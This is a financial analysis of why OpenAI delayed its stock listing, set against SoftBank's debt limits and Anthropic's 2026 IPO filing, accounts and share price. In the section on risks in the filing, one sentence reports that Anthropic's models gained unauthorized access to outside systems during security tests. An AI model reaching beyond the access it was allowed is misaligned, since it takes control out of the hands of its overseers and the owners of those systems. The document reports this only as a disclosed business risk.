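A fall in OpenAI's valuation would now hurt SoftBank more than delaying the listing by another few months. SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its assets, and below 35 percent even in an emergency. An example with invented figures shows how SoftBank's ratio responds to a fall in OpenAI's value. A group with $300 billion of assets, half of them OpenAI shares, and $66 billion of net debt has a ratio of 22 percent. If OpenAI loses a third of its value, the group's assets fall to $250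 billion and its ratio rises to 26 percent, above the normal limit, without any new borrowing.

SoftBank benefits from a high price in every new round because it records changes in the value of its OpenAI shares as profit or loss each quarter. A rise in OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion would add about $52 billion to the value of a 13 percent stake. The *Financial Times* names SoftBank among the expected investors in the autumn round, and an existing shareholder has reasons to invest at $1.25 trillion that a new investor lacks. This is another reason to be careful about treating the autumn price as the market's opinion of OpenAI.

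### What OpenAI itself has borrowed

OpenAI has borrowed very little in its own name. In March it expanded a revolving credit facility, which works like an overdraft, to about $4.7 billion, but it had not drawn on the facility when the round closed. Eleven banks provide the facility. Four of them (JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui) also lent to SoftBank under the bridge loan, so they were exposed to OpenAI both directly and through SoftBank.

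At OpenAI's 2026 rate of cash burn, $4.7 billion would last less than six weeks. That is enough to cover a late payment from an investor but not to replace a funding round. OpenAI does not appear to have announced plans to borrow a larger sum.

Lenders have good reason to be cautious, because OpenAI currently spends $45 billion more cash a year than it brings in. Shareholders may make several times their investment if the company succeeds, but lenders get only interest and repayment. OpenAI also owns little equipment that a bank could seize and sell. If it borrowed enough to cover a full year's shortfall at 10 percent, the interest would add $4.5 billion to the next year's shortfall.

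Other companies owe most of the large debts connected with OpenAI. They borrow to build its data centres or, in SoftBank's case, to buy its shares. OpenAI does not have to repay those loans, but it depends on them. If lenders lost confidence in SoftBank or the data centre builders, OpenAI could lose a source of investment or get computing capacity late, even if it had plenty of cash.

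## How Anthropic prepared and completed its own offering

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In 2026 it faced much the same problem as OpenAI. It had promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and it was approaching many of the same investors for money. Anthropic chose to raise the money on the stock market.

### From the draft to the first trade

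Anthropic (2026) announced the draft on 1 June and wrote that it gave the company "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". It named no date, price or number of shares, so it had committed to no more than OpenAI did a week later. Four days before submitting the draft, Anthropic had announced a private round of $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, and on the day of the submission its annualized revenue passed $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

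The confidential stage lasted 21 weeks, during which parts of the draft leaked to reporters. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. It planned to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT but still gave no price.

The accounts in that version stopped at 30 June, and some critics accused the company of hiding a bad third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought 26 days was too little time to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1, and he expected the missing quarter in the next amendment. Anthropic filed that amendment on 2 November. The quarter was weaker, but investors had 16 days to study it before Anthropic set the price.

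Under the SEC's 15-day rule, the roadshow could start no earlier than 10 November, so it lasted at most eight days. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83, about 6 percent above the top of the range. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) attributes the higher price to strong demand, citing press reports.

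The first trade the next day was at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares closed just over $97, which left investors who had received shares in the offering up 17 percent and those who bought at the opening down 13 percent.

### What the offering raised

Reports of the listing give several totals, from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion, because Anthropic sold shares, at $83 each, in more than one way.

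| Part of the sale | Shares, millions | Billions of dollars | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main offering | 956 | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares in the main offering | 24 | 2.0 | The sellers |
| Banks' option | 147 | 12.2 | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313 | 26.0 | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 | 119.5 | |

The main offering raised $81.3 billion. The banks also had a 30-day option to buy 15 percent more shares. In a large offering, banks usually sell these extra shares to investors at the start and decide afterwards where to buy them. If the price falls below the offering price, they buy the shares on the exchange, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company at the offering price.

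Anthropic's shares rose, and the banks had used the whole option by 20 November, when Anthropic announced that the sale had closed. That brought the IPO's total to $93.5 billion, more than the $85 billion SpaceX raised in June. It also meant the banks probably had no extra shares left to buy back when the price fell the following week.

In the private placement, Anthropic separately sold $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a unit of the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies make chips, rent out computing, or both, so much of this money may return to them as payment for Anthropic's computing. Amazon's investment in OpenAI raises the same concern. The $93.5 billion, which excludes the placement, is therefore a better measure of public demand for Anthropic's shares.

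Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as the $122 billion OpenAI's investors promised in March. Inquisitr, citing Axios, puts Anthropic's value at the offering price at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees, lenders and others have a right to receive later. On that basis, Anthropic sold about 8 percent of the company, compared with the 14.3 percent OpenAI sold in March.

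### The share price since

Anthropic's shares fell on their second day. *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they were down 6 percent before the market opened. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports a larger drop as AI shares fell more widely. Anthropic's shares still closed below $83 on 25 November, so for a time everyone who had bought in the offering and kept their shares had a loss.

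Anthropic's shares then rose over six trading days to close at $121.04 on 3 December, 46 percent above the offering price, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The next morning they reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

The small number of shares trading helps explain such swings. The IPO shares are less than 9 percent of the total, and a standard 180-day lock-up on insiders' shares would end in mid-May 2027. Nasdaq also announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, so funds that copy the index will have to buy the shares at any price. Traders buying ahead of those funds may account for some of December's price.

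*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion before the listing. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth a quarter less than the top of that range. The price was still above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Technology shares dropped sharply at the end of October, which probably explains much of why the valuation fell well short of what people had expected that month.

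Whether Anthropic has since reached $2 trillion depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch gives a market value of $1.58 trillion for 3 December, which implies about 13 billion shares. The fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offering price implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth almost $2.2 trillion at $121.04. Constantin's report that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day also fits the larger count. Because the $1.5 trillion and $1.58 trillion values use different share counts, they differ by only 5 percent, although each share had gained 46 percent since the offering.

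### Three quarters of accounts

The S-1 and its amendment give Anthropic's results by quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the unaudited third-quarter figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half computing cost, and subtracting Tully's second-quarter figure from it gives the first-quarter cost.

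| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Cost of computing | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8 to 10.5 (estimate) |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The estimate of computing costs for the third quarter starts from total costs of $17.5 billion, minus a $2.0 billion charge for donations. Costs other than computing were about $5.0 billion in the second quarter. If those other costs stayed at that level, computing cost $10.5 billion in the third quarter. If they grew as fast as revenue, computing cost about $8 billion.

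Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss of $567 million mainly on two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, almost as much as its entire computing bill for the previous quarter. The company wrote that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The other was the $2.0 billion non-cash charge from a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

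Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out donations and the pay that staff receive in shares. On that basis, the company earned $2.5 billion in the quarter. OpenAI's adjusted loss also leaves out share pay, but OpenAI has no comparable reported donation charge. A fair comparison should therefore count Anthropic's $2.0 billion in donations as an expense, which reduces its adjusted profit to about $0.5 billion. The figures also imply that share pay cost Anthropic about $1.0 billion in the quarter, against up to $2.6 billion at OpenAI.

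Anthropic's business generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment, which left about $3.45 billion. Its adjusted profit for the half was $1.6 billion, so more than half of the cash came from other sources, such as interest, customer prepayments or bills it had not yet paid. Prepayments and unpaid bills keep adding cash only if the business keeps growing.

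Published figures for Anthropic's available funds vary with what they include. Tully gives $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, and Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay if it drew on it. Adding the proceeds of the IPO and the placement to Mowshowitz's figure would give Anthropic almost $250 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing, so it had used only about $10 billion in its first five years. OpenAI burned roughly $39 billion between January 2025 and September 2026.

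### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Revaluing its convertible notes caused $72.4 billion of the loss.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 million when its shares are worth $10 each, and lets the lender take a million shares instead of repayment. If a later funding round values the shares at $50 each, the lender can claim shares worth $50 million. The company then has to raise the debt it records from $10 million to $50 million and count the $40 million increase as a loss.

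Anthropic's loss was so large because its share price in private rounds had risen so fast. The same thing happened in the third quarter, when revaluing notes and similar rights accounted for $21.9 billion of the company's $23.3 billion loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Apart from the revaluation, Anthropic's expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, including other charges that used no cash. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) mentions the accounting charge for the nine months as a whole, but not when it gives the quarter's loss alongside its revenue, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic spent $40 billion in three months.

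OpenAI's $41.55 billion charge in 2025 arose in the same way. Before the S-1 appeared, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, used OpenAI's leaked accounts as a guide to reading Anthropic's.

Such a charge uses no cash, but the company's other owners bear a cost. In the example, they give up shares worth $50 million in return for $10 million. They would have kept a larger part of the company if it had sold fewer notes or sold them later. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice. If so, the fully diluted share count should include them.

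### Weak points in the filing

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second, and growth appears to have been slower still after July. Annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July. If that figure was July's revenue multiplied by twelve, July's revenue was $5.4 billion, and August and September averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7 percent more. Discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the increase between the two quarters by about $600 million.

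Mowshowitz blames the products. He says customers disliked several versions of Claude, some worried about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and OpenAI's competing Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and also mentions claims that business customers use less AI in the summer. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50 percent over the same months, so a seasonal dip cannot have affected the whole industry much.

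The computing contracts are a bigger risk. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion from the October filing, which gave no total. The November amendment gave one, $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes breaks it down:

| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Due by the end of 2030 | 447.5 |
| Due later, almost all from 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 |
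| Total | 895.4 |
| Of the total, due within 12 months of 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Of the total, cancellable or dependent on conditions | 213.8 |
| Expected payments outside the total | 150 to 175 |

About $680 billion is therefore firm. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Its cash could cover a shortfall for some time, but the company has in effect bet that its sales will keep growing quickly. Some contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that it expected its losses to continue and that the spending might not lead to more revenue.

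Anthropic has mostly rented complete data centres, but it now plans to buy the chips for some of them, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. It expects this to be cheaper than renting capacity at short notice. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. The arrangement requires a lot of cash upfront, so Anthropic's equipment spending, which was small in the first half, is likely to rise.

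Buyers of the listed shares get little control. The seven founders hold Class F shares with special voting rights, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public purpose, holds another special share, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would take over only after enough founders had left. OpenAI shareholders would have similarly limited control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints that company's directors.

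Anthropic depends on a few customers and partners. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, around $8 billion. Nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be about $2 billion over nine months, and Anthropic will lose some of this revenue if it enforces the policies more strictly.

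About 94 pages of the filing cover risks. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. The company also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, which could expose it to claims or new rules. In the November amendment, it added that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Crossing that threshold could trigger extra safety rules under the policy, which may add to the company's costs.

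### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's figures below come mostly from press reports of what it told investors, while Anthropic's come mostly from its filing. Anthropic's valuation is based on the fully diluted share count and the closing price on 3 December.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | Leaked against filed, and neither audited. Anthropic includes its cloud partners' cut, and would report about $15.6 billion without it. |
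| Operating loss with share pay, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Anthropic's loss includes a $2.0 billion donation charge. |
| Cash flow, first half of 2026 | As much as −$17.5 billion | +$3.45 billion | OpenAI's figure is an estimate that spreads a full-year forecast evenly from April. Its burn sped up later, so the true figure is probably smaller. |
| Commitments due by 2030 | $665 billion | $447.5 billion | OpenAI's dates from the end of March, Anthropic's from early November. Anthropic has also promised $448 billion for later years. |
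| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $2.2 trillion | A few private investors agreed OpenAI's price. Only a small part of Anthropic's shares trade. |

Anthropic and OpenAI count partner sales differently, which narrows Anthropic's revenue lead but doesn't reverse it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* said in June that the SEC would look closely at this difference. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came through partners who kept 16 percent, their cut would be about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue would still be over 50 percent higher than OpenAI's after subtracting that cut, as OpenAI does.

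Radar Digital's ratio, in which OpenAI's operating loss was nearly 24 times Anthropic's, is correct for the third quarter, and both losses include share-based pay. But the ratio exists only because of the donation charge, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

OpenAI lost $12.9 billion more than Anthropic in the quarter. Its revenue was $7.0 billion lower and its costs were $6.0 billion higher. If Anthropic also left its partners' cut out of its revenue and costs, the gaps would be about $5.6 billion in revenue and $7.3 billion in costs. OpenAI's larger loss therefore came about equally from lower revenue and higher costs.

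The totals that newspapers usually print for the two companies' spending commitments are misleading because they cover different periods. Anthropic's $895.4 billion is larger than OpenAI's $665 billion, but it runs to 2045. OpenAI has promised about 50% more than Anthropic in payments due by 2030. At the third quarter's pace, those payments equal nearly 17 years of revenue for OpenAI and between six and seven years for Anthropic, so both companies need to grow a great deal, OpenAI more than Anthropic.

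Private investors nonetheless valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO paid about 22 times revenue. By 3 December, Anthropic's share price had risen to about 32 times revenue, similar to the multiple OpenAI's private investors had paid.

### How the two businesses differ

Anthropic focused on business customers from early on. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave this as the main reason Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in June, but warned that the lead could be brief. Businesses began to supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue only in the second half of the year.

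According to the S-1, more than 11,900 of those customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Most pay by use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. When a customer who pays by use gives Claude twice as much work, Anthropic's costs rise, but it also earns about twice as much. When a ChatGPT subscriber on a fixed monthly fee does the same, OpenAI's costs rise without any added revenue.

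Usage fees are less dependable than subscriptions, however. A software company can move its work to a cheaper model within days, as some did during the summer's price cuts, whereas many households keep paying for a subscription they hardly use.

OpenAI's many free users also help explain why its computing brings in less revenue. Claude has a free version too, but far fewer consumers use Claude.

The largest difference is probably in research and training. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, an average of $9.6 billion per half-year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was already larger than OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure includes researchers' salaries and comes from an earlier year. OpenAI has also paid for projects that Anthropic has mostly avoided, such as a video app and a consumer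 device.

As Anthropic grew, it earned more revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. The figure was less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. In the third it was probably between $1.60 and $2.10, so the improvement had stopped or reversed, at least for now. Anthropic could become more like OpenAI if it has to cut prices again while its long contracts begin.

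### What a filed S-1 discloses

Anthropic's S-1 shows how much the company must pay under its contracts within a year, how much by 2030, and how much it could still cancel. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of its $665 billion in orders are firm and which are optional, and estimates of how long its cash will last depend heavily on the split between them.

A company with a public S-1 also has to explain why its results changed. Anthropic gave dollar amounts for the short-notice computing, donations and price cuts that affected its third quarter. The reports on OpenAI's third quarter don't include this kind of breakdown. Outsiders also don't know how much of OpenAI's revenue depends on its five largest customers.

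Leaked figures are a weak substitute for filed ones. Before the amendment, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and, citing Bloomberg, its adjusted margin at 11 percent. The filed figures were $17.0 billion and 15 percent. The earlier revenue figure was almost right, but the profit implied by the two earlier numbers was a quarter too low, perhaps because they were preliminary or excluded different costs than the filing did. OpenAI's leaked revenue may likewise be more reliable than its leaked losses.

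The S-1 also omits some of what investors wanted to know. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the filing, Harrison Rolfes hoped to learn how many customers keep paying a steady amount. Anthropic instead reported a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means its customers of a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. The figure would be the same if half of them had left and the rest spent 18 times as much. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, now has to publish quarterly reports, and these should gradually show which case is closer to the truth.

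## Which reasons for the delay the evidence supports

OpenAI and its executives have given three reasons for not listing in 2026: some of its plans are easier to carry out as a private company, it has enough money to choose its own date, and AI safety needs attention first. The reason newspapers repeat most often, that Altman insists on a $1 trillion valuation, comes from unnamed sources. Outsiders have inferred several other reasons.

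| Reason | Who gives it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More freedom as a private company | OpenAI, June | Official statement |
| AI safety | Altman, September | On the record |
| Enough cash to wait | Friar, August | Remarks to staff, relayed by two unnamed people |
| A price of at least $1 trillion | People involved in the talks, June | Unnamed sources |
| Weak markets after SpaceX's listing | The same people | Unnamed sources |
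| Doubts about financial reporting and revenue | Friar, reportedly, in the spring | Second-hand press reports |
| Investors need more time to judge the computing contracts | PitchBook | Inference |
| OpenAI's unusual structure | 钛媒体 | Inference |
| Elon Musk's lawsuits | Press commentary | Inference |

### The $1 trillion price

In June, OpenAI's advisers told Altman the company could list in 2027 at a $1 trillion valuation, or sooner at a lower one. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to the *New York Times* report that The Decoder summarizes.

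The advisers could not promise the 2027 price because they were predicting OpenAI's revenue and market sentiment a year ahead. OpenAI had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to a CNBC report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, so the estimate probably came mostly from the bankers' own judgement.

Waiting could still make a $1 trillion valuation easier to justify, because OpenAI's revenue is growing. That valuation was 37 times annual revenue at the second quarter's pace of $26.8 billion a year, and 25 times at the third quarter's pace. It will fall to 19 times if OpenAI takes in the $13 billion it expects for the fourth quarter. Investors who would have refused to pay the June multiple might accept a much lower one, unless they become more pessimistic about AI companies in the meantime.

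The Decoder compares Altman's $1 trillion minimum with OpenAI's pre-money valuation of $730 billion in March. The post-money valuation of $852 billion is more relevant, because a listing below it would have left the March investors with a loss. OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse such a price even without Altman's minimum. The minimum therefore mattered most if the advisers expected a price between $852 billion and $1 trillion.

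OpenAI's private fundraising in the autumn fits this explanation only partly. Investors bought shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25% above Altman's reported minimum. In September, the month he ruled out a 2026 listing, the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If Altman had been waiting only for a $1 trillion valuation, September would have been a good time to list.

OpenAI may have doubted that public investors would pay as much as its private backers had. EconoTimes reports that even when raising money privately, OpenAI lowered both its price and its fundraising target after demand fell short. Anthropic's offering gives a rough idea of what public investors would have paid. They bought Anthropic's shares at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a multiple that would value OpenAI at around $880 billion. OpenAI might have got less because Anthropic, unlike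 OpenAI, was close to breaking even. By 3 December, however, Anthropic's shares had risen to about 32 times revenue, which would value OpenAI at $1.28 trillion, so whether OpenAI could have listed above $1 trillion may have depended on the week it chose.

### SpaceX and the stock market

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised more than $85 billion in June in what was then the largest IPO in history. It reached a valuation of $1.77 trillion on its first trading day. Later that month its shares fell 24 percent, from a high of $202 to $153. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisers took this as a warning and told the company that individual investors were unlikely to be very enthusiastic about its shares.

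A poor start for one very large listing can hurt the next. Funds that have just bought SpaceX shares have less money for OpenAI's, and investors who have lost money may demand a lower price. In August, CNBC still listed SpaceX's uneven trading among the things OpenAI's investors were watching, according to Dina.

SpaceX's offering went less badly than the 24 percent fall suggests, because investors in the offering paid the offering price, not the later peak. Anthropic's shares also fell early, dropping more than 25 percent from the price of their first trade within a week, but by 3 December they had risen back above that price.

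Anthropic's sale also shows that a large AI company could list in a weak market. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range less than three weeks after the Nasdaq's slide at the end of October. But its accounts were much stronger than OpenAI's, and its valuation was still well below what people had expected in October. The weak market seems to have lowered the price without preventing the sale, and a lower price can be enough to delay a listing if the company refuses to sell below a fixed price.

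Market weakness explains OpenAI's hesitation in June better than it explains Altman's decision in September to rule out a 2026 listing. The Nasdaq reached its record less than four weeks after that decision.

### Losses, missed targets and computing contracts

Losses alone cannot explain the delay, because companies that lose money often go public. Uber listed in 2019 after an operating loss of $3 billion the year before. The electric vehicle maker Rivian had almost no revenue when it listed in 2021 and raised about $12 billion. Anthropic listed despite an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter.

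OpenAI was also losing money when it was preparing to list in 2026. It hired bankers and submitted its draft despite an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Large losses can even be a reason to list sooner, because the company needs the money.

OpenAI's losses can still delay the listing by lowering the share price. Uber lost 27 cents per dollar of revenue in the year before its IPO, whereas OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar in the third quarter of 2026. In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion it now expects to burn in 2026 leaves $233 billion for the following four years. It should have about $97 billion of cash at the end of 2026, so it would need roughly $136 billion more. If it raised all of that by selling new shares at a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, today's shares would make up only 88 percent of the company. Investors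 who expect this dilution will pay less for each share.

Losses also matter because a public company has to disclose them. If OpenAI had published an S-1 in early October, its latest accounts would probably have been for the second quarter, when its adjusted loss was $1.50 per dollar of revenue, the worst of the year so far. A later filing can include the third quarter, when that loss fell to $1.09. OpenAI would also have to disclose in it how much it owes under its computing contracts and when those payments are due.

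Before the summer, OpenAI missed its own target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users and several monthly revenue targets, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*. Shares in several of OpenAI's technology partners fell on the news. Friar rejected the gloomier interpretations, saying the company was "going up a vertical wall of demand" and ahead of its overall plan.

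Those misses explain the June reports better than they explain what happened later. The Decoder put ChatGPT's weekly users at around 900 million in June, but figures published in November imply almost 1.2 billion. Revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter. In August, Friar had told staff that fast growth might allow a listing before 2027. OpenAI grew fast but still did not list in 2026, so something other than weak sales must have been holding it back by then.

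Better sales would not quickly remove the reason PitchBook gave for the delay. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* reports that the firm predicted a listing in the middle or latter part of 2027. PitchBook argued that investors would want several more quarters of steady results before they could judge whether $1.15 trillion of infrastructure deals would ever produce spare cash. It considered the deals fixed, so OpenAI would have to keep paying even if its growth slowed.

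The amount of extra evidence a delay provides depends on when OpenAI lists. A company listing in mid-November, as Anthropic did, can show results through September. If OpenAI listed in June 2027, it would have to show results through March, which adds two quarters, while a January listing would add none. PitchBook's argument therefore supports a listing late in the first half of 2027 or later much better than one in January.

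Some of PitchBook's figures now look too pessimistic. It calculated that OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone would cost $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI's projected revenue for that year. OpenAI has since told investors to expect 2027 revenue of $105 billion. The $1.15 trillion total probably also overstates how much OpenAI has firmly promised to pay. PitchBook put Anthropic's infrastructure burden at a twelfth of OpenAI's, but by November, Anthropic's commitments due by 2030 were about two-thirds of OpenAI's.

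The basic argument still holds after these corrections. To meet its 2027 revenue forecast, OpenAI must triple its sales in a year, and investors can judge much better whether it will do so after seeing the first quarter's results. This gives investors a good reason to want a delay, but it is weaker evidence of why OpenAI delayed, because PitchBook does not know what OpenAI's directors discussed.

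### Whether OpenAI was ready

In the spring, press reports said that the two OpenAI executives most important to an IPO disagreed about when to list. IBTimes UK, citing Gizmodo, reported that Altman wanted to list in the fourth quarter of 2026 and Friar preferred 2027. Friar reportedly doubted that OpenAI could meet public companies' reporting standards or that its revenue was growing fast enough to withstand investors' scrutiny. She also told colleagues that OpenAI's computing commitments could strain its finances unless growth accelerated.

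Reuters reported in October 2025 that Friar had told associates the company was aiming for a 2027 listing, which makes this more plausible. But she could have expected a 2027 listing without opposing an earlier one. In August 2026 she told staff that a listing could still come sooner, which she probably would not have said if she thought the finance department could not be ready that year.

Altman and Friar issued a joint statement denying that they disagreed about spending on computing. PitchBook found the denial more revealing than the missed revenue targets, and took it as a sign of deeper friction. That is a weak inference, because executives have reason to deny such a report whether or not it is true. The denial also concerned spending, so Altman and Friar could have agreed about that and still disagreed about the listing date.

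If the reports are right, Altman changed his mind between the spring and late June. During that time, SpaceX's shares fell and his advisers told him that a 2026 listing would bring a lower price. Friar had doubts before then, but Altman had apparently been willing to go ahead despite them.

Outsiders can see little of OpenAI's financial reporting. The company had audited accounts for 2025 and submitted a draft S-1 in June, so it had done much of the preparation. A newly listed company generally doesn't have to formally assess its internal controls until its second annual report, but it must produce reliable quarterly results from the start. Brockman's remark in November that OpenAI would be ready in 2027 suggests that some work remained, but he did not say what.

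OpenAI did not correct the $70 billion revenue figure in the autumn, which also suggests that it had more to do before listing, because a listed company would have had to correct such a mistake. Dina reports, citing CNBC, that in August some investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before a listing and were nervous about a series of executive departures.

OpenAI's structure is a less convincing reason for the delay, although 钛媒体 names it alongside market swings. The OpenAI Foundation was already appointing the company's directors when OpenAI was planning to list in 2026, so the structure cannot explain why the plan changed. PitchBook gave OpenAI its lowest score, 3 out of 10, for governance. A low score might reduce what investors will pay, but the buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted very little control over that company.

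### Elon Musk's lawsuits

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its purpose as a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion in damages and a court order undoing the change to a for-profit company, according to IBTimes UK. The lawsuit would have been a serious obstacle to an IPO, because the damages he sought were larger than the March fundraising round and buyers of the shares could not have been sure that the company would keep its legal form.

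OpenAI won that case on 18 May 2026. The court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict concerned only the filing deadline, a successful appeal could revive the dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

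In June, a San Francisco judge dismissed a separate suit by Musk's AI company xAI, ruling that the company had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The lawsuits are an unlikely cause of the delay, because OpenAI's legal position had improved just before it began to hesitate. It announced its draft S-1 three weeks after winning in Oakland. About ten days after the trade secrets ruling, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. IBTimes UK's argument that a 2027 listing would leave time to deal with Musk made more sense before the Oakland verdict.

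One large case remains, in which Musk's companies X Corp and SpaceXAI accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. The companies resolved their claims against Apple in September, but not those against OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026). A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, 凤凰网 reports, citing Reuters. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also represents the game developer Epic in its case against Apple's app store.

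US law triples the damages in successful private antitrust cases, so the trial could affect the price of OpenAI's shares. It would not prevent a listing, provided the S-1 described the case, and Anthropic listed during its own dispute with the Pentagon. But the trial falls in the middle of the period when OpenAI now hopes to list, and investors would face less uncertainty if the company waited for the verdict. None of the reports gives the trial as a reason for the new date.

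### Freedom and safety

In June, OpenAI wrote that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. This is the vaguest of the reasons for the delay, because OpenAI did not name the plans. Since then it has cut prices aggressively and spent far more cash than it had forecast, which is at least consistent with this reason. A listed company could have done the same, but its shareholders would have demanded an explanation and its share price might have fallen.

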